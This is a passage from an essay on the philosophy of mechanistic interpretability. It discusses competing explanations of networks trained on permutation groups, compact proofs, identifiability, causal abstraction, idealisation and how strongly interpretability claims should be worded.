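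In the coset account, a neuron tests whether the product $xy$ belongs to a particular coset, for example whether $xy$ sends 1 to 2. It does so exactly when $y$ sends 1 to the number that $x$ sends to 2. In this example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the values 2, 0 and −2. The neuron takes the value of the number that $x$ sends to 2 and subtracts the value of the number to which $y$ sends 1. With the $x$ and $y$ from earlier, both numbers are 1, so the result is 2 − 2 = 0, and $xy$ does send 1 to 2.

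If the result is positive, the neuron activates, and its output weights favour the answers that don't send 1 to 2. If it is negative, the product doesn't send 1 to 2 either, but ReLU discards that information. According to Stander and colleagues, other neurons with the signs reversed therefore have to supply it. Together, such neurons can rule out every wrong answer.

For each neuron, the team searched all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the one that fitted best. They measured how much the neuron's input values vary within that subgroup's cosets, compared with how much they vary overall. In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on $S_6$, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within cosets, and for most of those the ratio was below one in a million. Removing the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

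Stander and colleagues also argued against the matrix account. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons with different subgroups of the same type, such as the subgroup that fixes 1 and the subgroup that fixes 2, the average was −0.2%, even though such neurons often share a representation.

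### Why the tests didn't decide between them

We can't settle the dispute from the network's scores. In the standard representation, the trace of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$ is one less than the number of items that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place. In $S_3$, that is 3 − 1 = 2 for the right answer, and 0 or −1 for a wrong one. The number of items sent to the same place is also the number of these cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share, so a network that counts shared cosets will produce the scores that the matrix account predicts.

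The ablation doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because both predict the damage. Whether $xy$ sends 1 to 2 depends on which coset contains $xy$, and the indicator for this (1 if it does, 0 if not) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of the standard representation's matrix $\rho(xy)$. Erasing everything in the neurons that corresponds to those entries would therefore also erase the information about cosets.

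Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by intervening on their networks, and the results fitted it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same interventions on networks that can't work this way. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Their networks learned to add whole numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so there are no useful cosets to compare.

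| Change to the network | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the stored values for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets of values | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

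Every change had an effect in the same direction in both groups. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both. Stander and colleagues had cited this drop as a strange result that only the coset account predicts. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't was weak evidence for it.

### What both accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues think both teams described individual neurons correctly but lacked a precise picture of how the neurons combine. The matrix account treats the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account requires only that a neuron's two values cancel when the product is in the right coset. Many sets of values meet this requirement, but some would also nearly cancel for many other products, and the network would then perform badly. The coset account also leaves the output weights largely unspecified and omits the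 bias, which is large in practice.

In Wu and colleagues' own account, the values are the heights of the triangle's corners, measured along one direction in the plane. A suitable direction gives corners 1, 2 and 3 the heights 2, 0 and −2, the values used earlier. Wu and colleagues found that all the neurons within one circuit use heights along the *same* direction, and that there is at least one neuron for every pair of corners. They call the set of corners a *ρ-set*, meaning a set of vectors that the matrices of the representation rearrange among themselves.

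We can now work out why the right answer gets the highest score. Let $h_j$ be the height of corner $j$, and let $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $z = xy$. For the triangle, adding up the nine pairs gives each answer the following score, apart from a constant and a positive scale factor:

$$-\sum_j \max\big(0,\; h_{g(j)} - h_j\big).$$

This is minus the total distance by which $g$ moves corners upwards. The right answer moves no corners, so it scores 0. Each of the five wrong answers must move at least one corner up, and they score −2, −2, −4, −4 and −4. The network doesn't need neurons with reversed signs, because no corner can move down unless another moves up.

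This also explains why using absolute values makes a network that is already right more confident. Upward and downward movements always balance, so counting both doubles every difference between scores.

The account connects Chughtai and colleagues' finding that each neuron's values come from a single representation with Stander and colleagues' finding that these values are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that values with both properties must be heights of vectors in a ρ-set, and that neither property is enough alone. The account adds the relation between a neuron's inputs and its output weights, and the relation between neurons.

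It also accounts for a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Over 50 training runs, networks learned the standard representation more often than the "standard-sign" representation, whose matrices are the same size. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs $5^2 = 25$ neurons. The smallest ρ-set for standard-sign has ten, so a complete circuit needs 100.

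### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues judged the accounts with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method uses an explanation to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. Proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, and testing every input gives the exact figure. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than testing every input.

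For the permutation networks, the proof takes four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

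In the ρ-set account, the scores depend only on $g$, so the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair of inputs. Step 2 therefore takes one run of the idealised network instead of 14,400. Step 3 compares the idealised network with the real weights, so a false explanation can't produce too high a bound.

The team trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed accuracy of about 100%. The ρ-set proof took 0.75 seconds and gave an average bound of 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for roughly half. The coset proof gave a bound of 0% for every network, and the team couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix account either.

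Wu and colleagues traced many of the ρ-set proof's failures to networks whose neurons didn't share a single direction or that were missing some pairs of vectors. The average bound for the remaining 55 networks was 91.7%. Excluding networks after seeing the proof fail on them is less suspicious here than it would normally be, because the reasons are visible in the weights and the networks without a shared direction also had higher loss. The researchers say that they understand only about half of the networks, and that they discovered this through the failed proofs.

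The coset account's 0% bound is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because a low bound may reflect a poor proof. The proof has to assume the worst about everything the account leaves open, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. They also wrote the proofs for both accounts, and somebody who favoured cosets might have found a better one. A high bound is still strong evidence for an explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it directly rewards the explanatory virtues of accuracy and simplicity.

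A high bound shows that the idealised network is close enough to the real one to guarantee its answers, so any rival explanation would have to account for almost the same weights. It doesn't establish that an explanation is the only one, because two descriptions could account for those weights and differ only in their wording. Wu and colleagues, for example, restate their formula as a plane that separates the right answer's matrix from all the others.

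### Why this is hard to do for a language model

Gross and colleagues developed the method on 151 one-layer transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks attend most to the largest number and copy it. Trying every input took about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations and showed an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used some of this explanation took $2^{25}$ operations, about four million times fewer, and guaranteed an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof that used more of the explanation took $2^{21}$ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

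The guarantee weakened because the explanation was slightly wrong about the network's details. Each matrix contains small leftovers that look like noise. In practice they mostly don't add up to much, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so a proof has to cover the worst case. When the team simplified three matrices separately, the bound on their combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

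Worst-case error bounds get looser with depth. If each of 20 layers could at worst double the error from the layer before, the final bound would be about a million times the original error, even if the actual error stayed tiny. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but such estimates would not be proofs.

There is also no suitable theorem to prove about a language model. The method needs precise definitions of the inputs and of a correct answer, which are easy to give for permutations or for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for ordinary conversation. One could define a narrow task, such as naming the capital of the state containing a given city, but a proof would still have to bound the effect of everything in the model that the explanation leaves out.

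### Counting explanations in a tiny network

People came up with the two accounts in the permutation dispute themselves. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead searched systematically for all the explanations that satisfy common criteria. They borrowed the term *identifiability* from statistics. A method makes explanations identifiable if only one explanation of a given behaviour satisfies the given criteria.

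Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which computes XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two directions. In one, they looked for a circuit that does the task by itself, then for a way to read its neurons as logic gates. In the other, they started with an algorithm and looked for neurons whose activations correspond to its intermediate steps.

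| What might be unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly |
| The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 consistent readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Both of the algorithms they tried fitted perfectly |
| The place where an algorithm runs | 159 perfect matches between the two algorithms and parts of the network |

One algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that at least one is true. Their intermediate steps differ, so they seem to be competing explanations.

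Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its small final layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

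Some of these explanations conflict less than the counts suggest. If a network has redundant parts, many circuits can each be *sufficient* for the task. They conflict only if someone claims that the full network uses a particular one. The interpretations also multiply because the researchers read every neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It counts as an OR gate if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and as an AND gate if the threshold is between 1 and 2. Both readings are consistent, but it would be better to say that the neuron adds.

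Researchers nonetheless claim to have found *the* circuit for a task on evidence of this kind. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but they reasonably ask for evidence that the problem disappears in larger models.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who choose an algorithm and look for it in a network are using *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm and changing the matching activations always have corresponding effects. Researchers usually measure this by *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is how often the two outputs agree when they patch the activations for one step and make the same change in the algorithm. All 159 matches in the XOR network scored 100%.

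Méloux and colleagues think the full theory could help, because it is stricter than this score. It requires an explanation to account for all the network's states, with a causal justification for any component left out. An explanation based on one of several redundant circuits would fail unless it also covered the others.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found a problem with the theory itself. It proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be as complicated as one likes. Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations, a flexible enough mapping can translate each activation into whatever state the algorithm requires. In one experiment, such mappings matched an algorithm to language models with random weights with 100% accuracy, on the task of completing sentences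 like the one about Mary and John. The models couldn't do this task, so the match came from the mapping.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had similarly argued decades earlier that, under a loose enough definition of implementation, any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. The usual response is to restrict which mappings count. Most interpretability research allows only linear ones, which excludes the extreme cases but assumes that networks represent things linearly. Even simple mappings can leave several explanations that fit, as in the XOR experiment, where the mappings only sorted activations into zeros and ones.

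Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the approach in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* and argue that questions about what a system computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. This seems right, because a mapping that has memorised its examples should fail on new inputs. But a mapping that has itself learned to do the task could succeed on them, so researchers still need to limit the mapping's complexity or run the same search on a random network.

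### How much uniqueness does understanding need?

One could argue that nobody understands a network until only one explanation remains, because if two incompatible mechanisms fit everything a person knows, believing the right one would be luck. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability researchers tacitly expect a single explanation, and connect this expectation to people's preference for coherent accounts and definite conclusions.

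The permutation case partly supports this view. Wu and colleagues found the missing structure because they would not accept two inconsistent accounts. But the demand is too strong if it applies to every difference between accounts. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and physicists who know both don't understand mechanics any less. The demand would also imply that Stander and colleagues understood nothing about their networks, although they knew that the neurons were sensitive to cosets.

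A more pragmatic view is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. The developers of distributed alignment search made a similar argument in their reply to Makelov and colleagues. For permutations, whether an explanation passes this test depends on which predictions one asks for. The matrix and coset accounts both predicted the pattern of the scores. The coset account also predicted the direction of every intervention in the table, but it would have done the same for the networks that add modulo 53, where it is false.

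The accounts give different answers to harder questions. Suppose someone gives each neuron its own set of heights, while keeping its values constant on cosets and making them cancel in the right places. The coset account, as Stander and colleagues stated it, gives no reason to expect a change. The ρ-set account predicts that the right answer's lead will start to vary between inputs. The pragmatic view is therefore reasonable only for the questions that people have tested, and someone who wants to predict the effect of a new kind of intervention needs to know which mechanism is right.

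A third option is to assert only what all the surviving explanations have in common. In 2023 this would have meant saying that the neurons' values come from single representations and are constant on cosets, and that the scores rise with the number of items that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place. It would have left out the claims that the network multiplies matrices and that comparing cosets is the whole mechanism. The shared claims have held up well. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had both properties, including those that the ρ-set account doesn't explain.

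This seems the best policy of the three, but it has two weaknesses. First, the explanations may share very little. Some explanations of the XOR network probably share only the claim that it computes XOR, which everyone already knew. Second, the policy depends on which explanations people have thought of. Before Stander and colleagues published, the matrix account was the only one available for $S_5$, so everything in it counted as shared, including the matrix multiplication. A researcher who follows the policy therefore has to look for rival explanations, and should name the ones that remain.

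## Simplification: whether a short account of a large network can be true enough

Even the claims that every surviving explanation shares leave out most of what a network does. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" names three places, but Haiku does a vast number of calculations to produce its answer. The diagram behind that sentence also contains falsehoods. For example, it treats attention patterns as fixed, although changing a model's features can change them. When is an account like this a good simplification rather than simply wrong?

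### Whether understanding has to be true

*Factivists* hold that people understand something only if their account of it is true, at least in its main parts. Khalifa is a factivist, since he holds that understanding is knowledge of correct explanations. Scientists often use accounts they know to be false, which is a difficulty for factivists. In the model behind the ideal gas law, for example, molecules take up no space and never attract one another. No real gas is like that, yet a student who learns the model seems to understand gases better.

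In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding can include falsehoods if they are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. Factivists can more easily accept Michael Strevens's view that the false parts of a good idealisation mark the factors that make no difference to what is being explained. For example, the ideal gas model sets the attraction between molecules to zero. A competent reader learns from this that attraction hardly affects the pressure, which is true of a thin gas.

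Strevens's idea doesn't cover every useful falsehood. Angela Potochnik discusses a model of vampire bats, which feed regurgitated blood to other bats that have failed to find a meal. The model treats this as a repeated game between two bats and shows that returning favours benefits a bat in the long run. It also assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect how real bats evolve, but modellers leave them out because including them would hide the effect under study.

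Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, defends a non-factive view using devices that read the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement. The devices convert the activity of neurons into movements of a cursor or robotic limb. For nearly three decades, researchers did this with the population vector algorithm. It gives each neuron $i$ a preferred direction $\mathbf{p}_i$, then adds up these directions, weighted by how far the neuron's firing rate $r_i$ is above its average $\bar{r}_i$:

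$$\hat{\mathbf{d}} = \sum_i (r_i - \bar{r}_i)\,\mathbf{p}_i.$$

The algorithm assumes that firing follows the cosine of the angle between the intended and preferred directions, and that the preferred directions are spread evenly. Researchers now believe both assumptions are false. Newer methods predict better, but it is harder to see how they reach their predictions. Chirimuuta concludes that there is a trade-off between understanding and predictive accuracy. The newer methods represent the relationships in the data more accurately, so they should provide more understanding if understanding simply came from accurate representation.

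A factivist can reply that understanding requires grasping truths as well as having them available. The old algorithm includes the important truth that firing varies with direction, which anyone can grasp. A neural network may capture many more truths that nobody grasps.

The example also shows that a useful account needn't be close to the truth. Assuming that directions are evenly spread causes clear errors when researchers reconstruct past movements from recordings, but it does less harm in live use because the person's brain compensates for the bias. So whether or not understanding requires truth, we need a way to tell a false account that helps from one that only seems to help.

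### Rationalisation or idealisation

Some critics think that explanations produced after an AI system has made a decision do not give real understanding. Boris Babic and colleagues call them rationalisations that leave people with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs and answers this objection, using an explanation method called LIME as the main example.

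Suppose a network labels a photograph as a cat. LIME greys out different parts of the photograph and records how the network labels each altered version. It then fits a simple linear model to these results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. Finally, it displays the parts that matter most in the linear model. In one well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

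Fleisher states the objection as follows:

1. The explaining model computes a different function from the network.
2. It doesn't always give the same answers as the network.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give significant understanding.
4. Therefore, such explanations don't give significant understanding.

He accepts the first two premises. If a readable model always matched the network, people could use it instead. But he rejects the third, because the ideal gas law and the bat model have both faults and still give understanding. He argues that LIME's distortions, like those of the gas law and the bat model, are useful because they make the model simple enough to follow, flag features that make little difference, and focus on a pattern the reader cares about. Someone denied a loan, for instance, may want to know whether a slightly higher income would have changed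 the decision.

This is enough to defeat the third premise as a general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is good. Fleisher admits that mistakes can also make a model simpler. Physicists have independent evidence that attraction is weak in a thin gas, while LIME checks its linear model only against altered images that it generated. Fleisher also reports that different explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision. Settling such a disagreement requires a test of the network that doesn't rely on either method.

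### What a simplification has to get right

The van der Waals equation corrects the ideal gas law for the attraction between molecules ($a$) and the space they take up ($b$):

$$\left(p + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

For one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in a 24.9-litre container, the ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation both give a pressure of about 1 bar, differing by less than 0.1%. At 0.07 litres, the ideal gas law gives 356 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 517 bar. The ideal gas law's false assumptions are harmless in the first case but cause a serious error in the second, and physicists can calculate where the error becomes serious.

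This suggests four conditions for a good simplification:

1. It answers a stated question.
2. Correcting what it omits or distorts wouldn't change the answer by more than the question allows.
3. The causes it keeps have the effects it claims in the real system, not just in the simplified one.
4. People can tell where it stops working, using evidence that doesn't come from the account itself.

If what the account leaves out would change the answer to a question, or the causes it names don't have the claimed effects, the account is wrong for that question, however clear it is. If nobody knows its limits, it may still be right about the cases people have tested. The bat model can meet the second condition even though it leaves out real causes, because it is meant to show whether bats can benefit from returning favours, not how a particular colony evolved.

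People also have to say how precise an answer they need. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and adds that one must also choose how to measure precision.

### The Dallas model under these conditions

The replacement model, which substitutes a transcoder for Haiku's MLPs, works well for explaining why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the state features in Haiku itself, it gave the predicted answer. The state features therefore have the effect described in the short account, despite any distortion in the replacement model.

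The sentence is a worse answer to the question "How much of the probability of 'Austin' came from the Texas route?" The transcoder may exaggerate the shortcut, and correcting this could change the answer substantially. Strevens's account would justify leaving the shortcut out if it made no difference, but nobody has shown that.

Freezing attention is more like assuming that bats reproduce asexually, because it removes a real cause to make another easier to see. This does little harm when we ask which state the features represent, but it probably leaves out much of the answer when we ask how the model picked out 1945 as the year the Second World War ended.

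Researchers only partly know the limits of the replacement model. Large error terms show that the transcoder has missed a lot, but no theory predicts which prompts will give a useful graph.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter standard, *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation meets it to the extent that its intermediate activations match the network's at each layer, over a chosen set of inputs. If that set contains only the Dallas prompt, the local replacement model matches perfectly, because the team added the model's errors back in. The standard is therefore informative only over a wider range of inputs. Sensibly, they also require the causal structure to match. They want explanations that refer to real entities, and contrast these with explanations that use idealisations to help people understand. This requirement seems too strict if it excludes every idealisation, and it is hard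 to reconcile with their point about precision.

### Whether anything is left to explain

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, deny that interpretability has an unknown mechanism to simplify. They argue that experts already know how these networks work, because people designed and built them. Experts know a network's structure, its purpose and the function it is supposed to approximate. They can't predict everything it will do, but the same is true of pendulums and databases. Guest and colleagues think that people who call networks mysterious leave "understanding" undefined and help to sell AI. They also ask why someone who understands one unit of a network wouldn't understand thousands of them.

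The best objection uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, what algorithm it uses and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. Someone could know that a program plays chess, and have all its code, without knowing that it looks only three moves ahead and so misses threats that take four. The programmer who chose that limit could point it out, but nobody chose the algorithm in a trained network. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the idea that describing a model as matrix multiplication can settle questions about its causal mechanisms. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires understanding how the trained system works as a whole.

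The dispute about permutations shows the difference between these levels. Both teams knew the architecture, the task and every weight in their networks, but they still disagreed about the algorithm. Guest and colleagues could reply that the teams disagreed about what training had stored in the network, not about its mechanism. In that sense of "mechanism", they are right, and calling a network a black box is an exaggeration. But this doesn't settle which algorithm the networks used, and the ρ-set account answered what-if questions that knowing the architecture didn't.

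The argument counts against stories that present networks as unknowable minds, but it gives no reason to think that a story about a network's algorithm, partial or complete, is false.

### Too many weights for a paragraph

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott accept that much is unknown but doubt that people can state it briefly. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might be a kilobyte, a billion times less. They argue that if such a short account could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller.

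A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are only $2^{8000}$ different accounts of that length, but there are $2^{8 \times 10^{12}}$ possible one-terabyte files. Most short accounts would therefore have to fit an enormous number of different files, and a paragraph could not contain enough information to reconstruct an arbitrary model.

Explaining how something works doesn't require reconstructing it. A dictionary may have 100,000 entries, but one sentence about alphabetical order explains how to find any of them. Similarly, a language model might store thousands of facts about places and retrieve many of them in the same way. A short description could then cover how it retrieves those facts without listing them.

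Hendrycks and Hiscott reasonably reply that much of a model's complexity deals with cases that no simple rule covers. The risks often lie in these unusual cases. A rule that is right about 99.9% of a million requests is wrong about a thousand of them. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts performed worse.

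Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study networks from the top down, as meteorologists study weather without tracking molecules. They favour *representation engineering*, in which researchers find patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. But "this pattern represents honesty" is an even shorter account than a circuit diagram, so it should miss exceptions too. They reasonably value the method for the control it provides, but partial circuit accounts should also be judged by the control they provide. When they claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", they also don't account for the Dallas swap, published two months earlier.

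The compression objection is strong against stories that claim to explain a whole network. It is also a good reason not to rely on a partial story to rule out rare failures. But it doesn't count against a story that claims to cover only the capitals of US states.

### Concepts that people may not have

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful about explaining whole networks. They point out that a network can do well on new data only if it has learned regularities from its training data. Regularities make things compressible. For example, an equation and the starting conditions are enough to record a swinging pendulum's position over time. A network that generalises should therefore contain some structure that a shorter account could describe.

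People would also have to be able to understand that account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *explanatory optimism* for the conjecture that they can. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and the right aids. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The main threat to the conjecture would be *alien concepts*, which a network relies on but people can't grasp, however good the explanation.

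Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the conjecture is true, and they leave others to define the class of systems and prove or refute it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that a similar belief guides mechanistic interpretability as a whole, so a lot of research depends on an assumption that nobody has stated precisely enough to test.

The most serious problem is that a short description can still be incomprehensible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. Past successes are weak evidence against this problem because of how researchers choose their examples. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that methods developed on simple, hand-picked cases may find only the kinds of mechanism researchers already expect. If a network used a concept humans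 don't have, researchers might see only a feature they couldn't label, and choose a different prompt for the paper.

An optimist can reply that people can learn new concepts from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. All four got better at finding the program's moves in similar positions. But four players are a small sample, and grandmasters already know an exceptional amount about chess. The result suggests that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but not that they can learn all of them.

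If explanatory optimism is false, nobody will ever have a complete story about some networks. People could still understand the Dallas story because they already have the concept of Texas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if explanatory optimism is true, but this holds only if success means understanding most of a model.

### Explanations for computers to use

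Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, want formal explanations of a network's behaviour that a computer can find and use, even if no person could understand them. Unlike the compact proofs for small networks, these explanations don't have to provide certainty.

ARC's approach builds on *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022) by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. It treats quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are related, then revises the estimate. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when two features are both active, and each is active on one input in 100,000. If the features are independent, the network does this on one input in 10 billion. Researchers then analyze the weights and find that an earlier feature drives both, so when the first is active, the second is active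 half the time. The estimate rises to one in 200,000. Testing the network on 10,000 random inputs would probably reveal no failures in either case, so the explanation provides information that ordinary testing wouldn't.

But the first estimate was 50,000 times too low because it missed one connection. If a computer missed a similar connection in a large model, people who couldn't read the explanation would be unlikely to notice. The methods are also at an early stage. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tested several on small models. Extrapolating from the model's activations worked better than plain random sampling, but not as well as deliberately sampling inputs more likely to produce the rare output.

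ARC's researchers could reply that people reading a diagram would miss such connections too, and that ARC's estimates are meant to improve as a computer finds more arguments. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't yet show that the approach will work on a large model.

None of this counts against stories, partial or complete. If ARC succeeds, people could make networks safer without waiting for a story they can understand. In Siegel's terms, they would have an explanation without understanding, though they would still have to understand what the computer had estimated and why to trust its method.

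### Judging explanations by what they help people do

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind say they too have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now prefer to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods first.

In 2025, DeepMind researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. AI Frontiers reports that the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The researchers might have missed this if they had judged the autoencoders only by how readable their features were.

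A method can do well on a task without giving anyone understanding. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that successful prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. For example, a detector might recognise harmful requests by their vocabulary, score well on a test, and fail when users choose different words. Someone who understood that the detector was responding to vocabulary could have predicted the failure.

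Nanda and colleagues can reply by choosing harder tasks. The detector's score would fall if the test included reworded requests, and researchers could be scored on how well they predict which rewordings make it fail. Such a task measures understanding directly. But somebody has to think of the rewordings, so the tasks will always test for failures people already suspect. Broader research into how models work may still be worth doing because it can reveal failures nobody thought to test.

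The pragmatic approach gives a reason not to call a story a success just because it is readable, whether the story is partial or complete. It still allows for stories that help people do something, such as predict which cities a model will get wrong.

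## Strength of claim: saying no more than the evidence supports

An author can choose a good simplification and still word it too strongly. "Haiku's Texas features are active before it answers", "changing the Texas features changes the answer" and "Haiku works out the state first" could all be taken as descriptions of one finding, but each claims more than the one before. Features can be active without affecting the answer, and they can affect it without being a step of reasoning.

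### Association, intervention and the single case

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An *association* claim is that two things go together, for example that a probe can read the state from the activations. An *intervention* claim is about the effect of a change the researcher makes, usually averaged over many prompts. A *counterfactual* claim is about what the model would have output in one past run if something in that run had been different.

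Each level has its own *estimand*, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question. Let $T$ be the activity of Haiku's Texas features, and let $Y_x$ be the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento" on prompt $x$. If we write $Y_x(T{:=}0)$ for the score after someone sets those features to zero, and $x_0$ for the Dallas prompt, the estimands could be:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{association:} \quad & E[Y_x \mid T \text{ high}] - E[Y_x \mid T \text{ low}] \\
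\text{intervention:} \quad & E\big[Y_x(T{:=}0) - Y_x\big] \\
\text{single case:} \quad & Y_{x_0}(T{:=}0) - Y_{x_0}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $E$ is an average over a chosen set of prompts. Joshi and colleagues take from Pearl the rule that evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next.

Results on BERT illustrate the gap between association and intervention. A probe can read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy. But when another group removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before, which suggests that it made little use of that information.

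An average effect over several prompts doesn't determine the effect on any one of them. Suppose that zeroing the Texas features lowers the score by 1 on average over ten prompts. It might lower every score by 1, or it might lower five scores by 4 and raise the other five by 2. Someone who knew only the average couldn't say whether the score on the Dallas prompt rose or fell.

An author who writes down the estimand must also specify details that a story can omit, such as which prompts to average over and what to replace the Texas activity with. Joshi and colleagues add that a feature's label depends on the comparison that produced it. If all the Texas prompts mention Dallas and all the California prompts mention Oakland, the features that distinguish the two sets of prompts could represent the states or the cities.

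### Can't we just run it again?

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about language models are still largely unverifiable. This is surprising, because a researcher who has a network's weights can run the Dallas prompt normally, then run it again with one change. Doctors can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment, so they rely on averages over many patients.

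To explain the difficulty, Joshi and colleagues imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have said if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it has for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

1. *Abduction:* infer from the actual run whatever unrecorded circumstances led to its outcome.
2. *Action:* make the change.
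3. *Prediction:* work out the new outcome with those circumstances held fixed.

According to Joshi and colleagues, ordinary patching only does the second step, because it lacks a model of how the hidden variables interact.

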